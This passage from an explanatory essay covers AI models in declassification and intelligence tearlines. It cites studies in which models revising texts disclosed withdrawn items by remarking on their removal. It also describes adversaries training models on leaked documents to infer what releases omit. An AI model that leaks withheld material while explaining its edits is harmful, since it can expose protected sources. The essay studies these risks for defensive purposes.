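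Models can also reveal what they have removed. In *Nothing to See Here*, Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026) asked six models to revise texts after a user withdrew an item. About half of the final texts mentioned the change, and a reader who saw only the final text could recover the withdrawn item from about 13 percent of them. A tearline that began "I have removed the reference to the Heron intercept" would be worse than no tearline, because it would disclose the intercept it was meant to protect.

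Zhang and colleagues found that when they told a model its whole reply would go to the recipient, 36.4 percent of the texts still contained such remarks. Deleting the remarks afterwards worked much better. Of the 1,239 texts that contained one, a reader could recover the item from 303 before the deletion and 24 after it. Naming an item to exclude can also prompt a model to mention the exclusion. The safest method is probably to show the model only a short list of releasable facts.

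That method also leaves the hardest decisions to people. The Public Interest Declassification Board (2024) heard in a government presentation that some exemptions from declassification will always require human review. The State Department has had more success with routine material. A presentation published by the National Academies describes a model that made confident decisions on 61 percent of the department's cables, and human checkers agreed with about 99 percent of the decisions they sampled. But those cables were 25 years old. With tearlines, an error rate of 1 percent would mean ten mistakes in every thousand, and a single mistake could expose a living source.

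An agency also needs a model it can run on its own computers, since sending a secret report to an outside company would be a leak. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) tested a small model on consumer hardware and found that it outperformed earlier systems at finding sentences that officials may withhold because they record internal deliberations. GLM 5.2 did about as well as the larger companies' models in the redaction test, and its weights are public, so an agency with enough computing power could run it privately.

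Rivals will use models to read the results. In *AI and Declassification*, Klein (2024) warns that they could train a model on leaked American documents to guess what a new release leaves out. He too recommends testing a draft against such a model first, and warns that text released now must also withstand better models in later years. Klein describes a Canadian practice of replacing a secret passage with a general description in brackets, which hides the passage's length. In a message to Beijing, however, a bracket reading "[source of the information]" would confirm that there was a source to look for.

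A person who knows the original still has to read the final text, as the phrase "two days" in the Heron report shows. A model that was not given the intercept would pass the phrase as harmless, and one that was given it might catch the problem but might then mention the intercept when explaining the cut.
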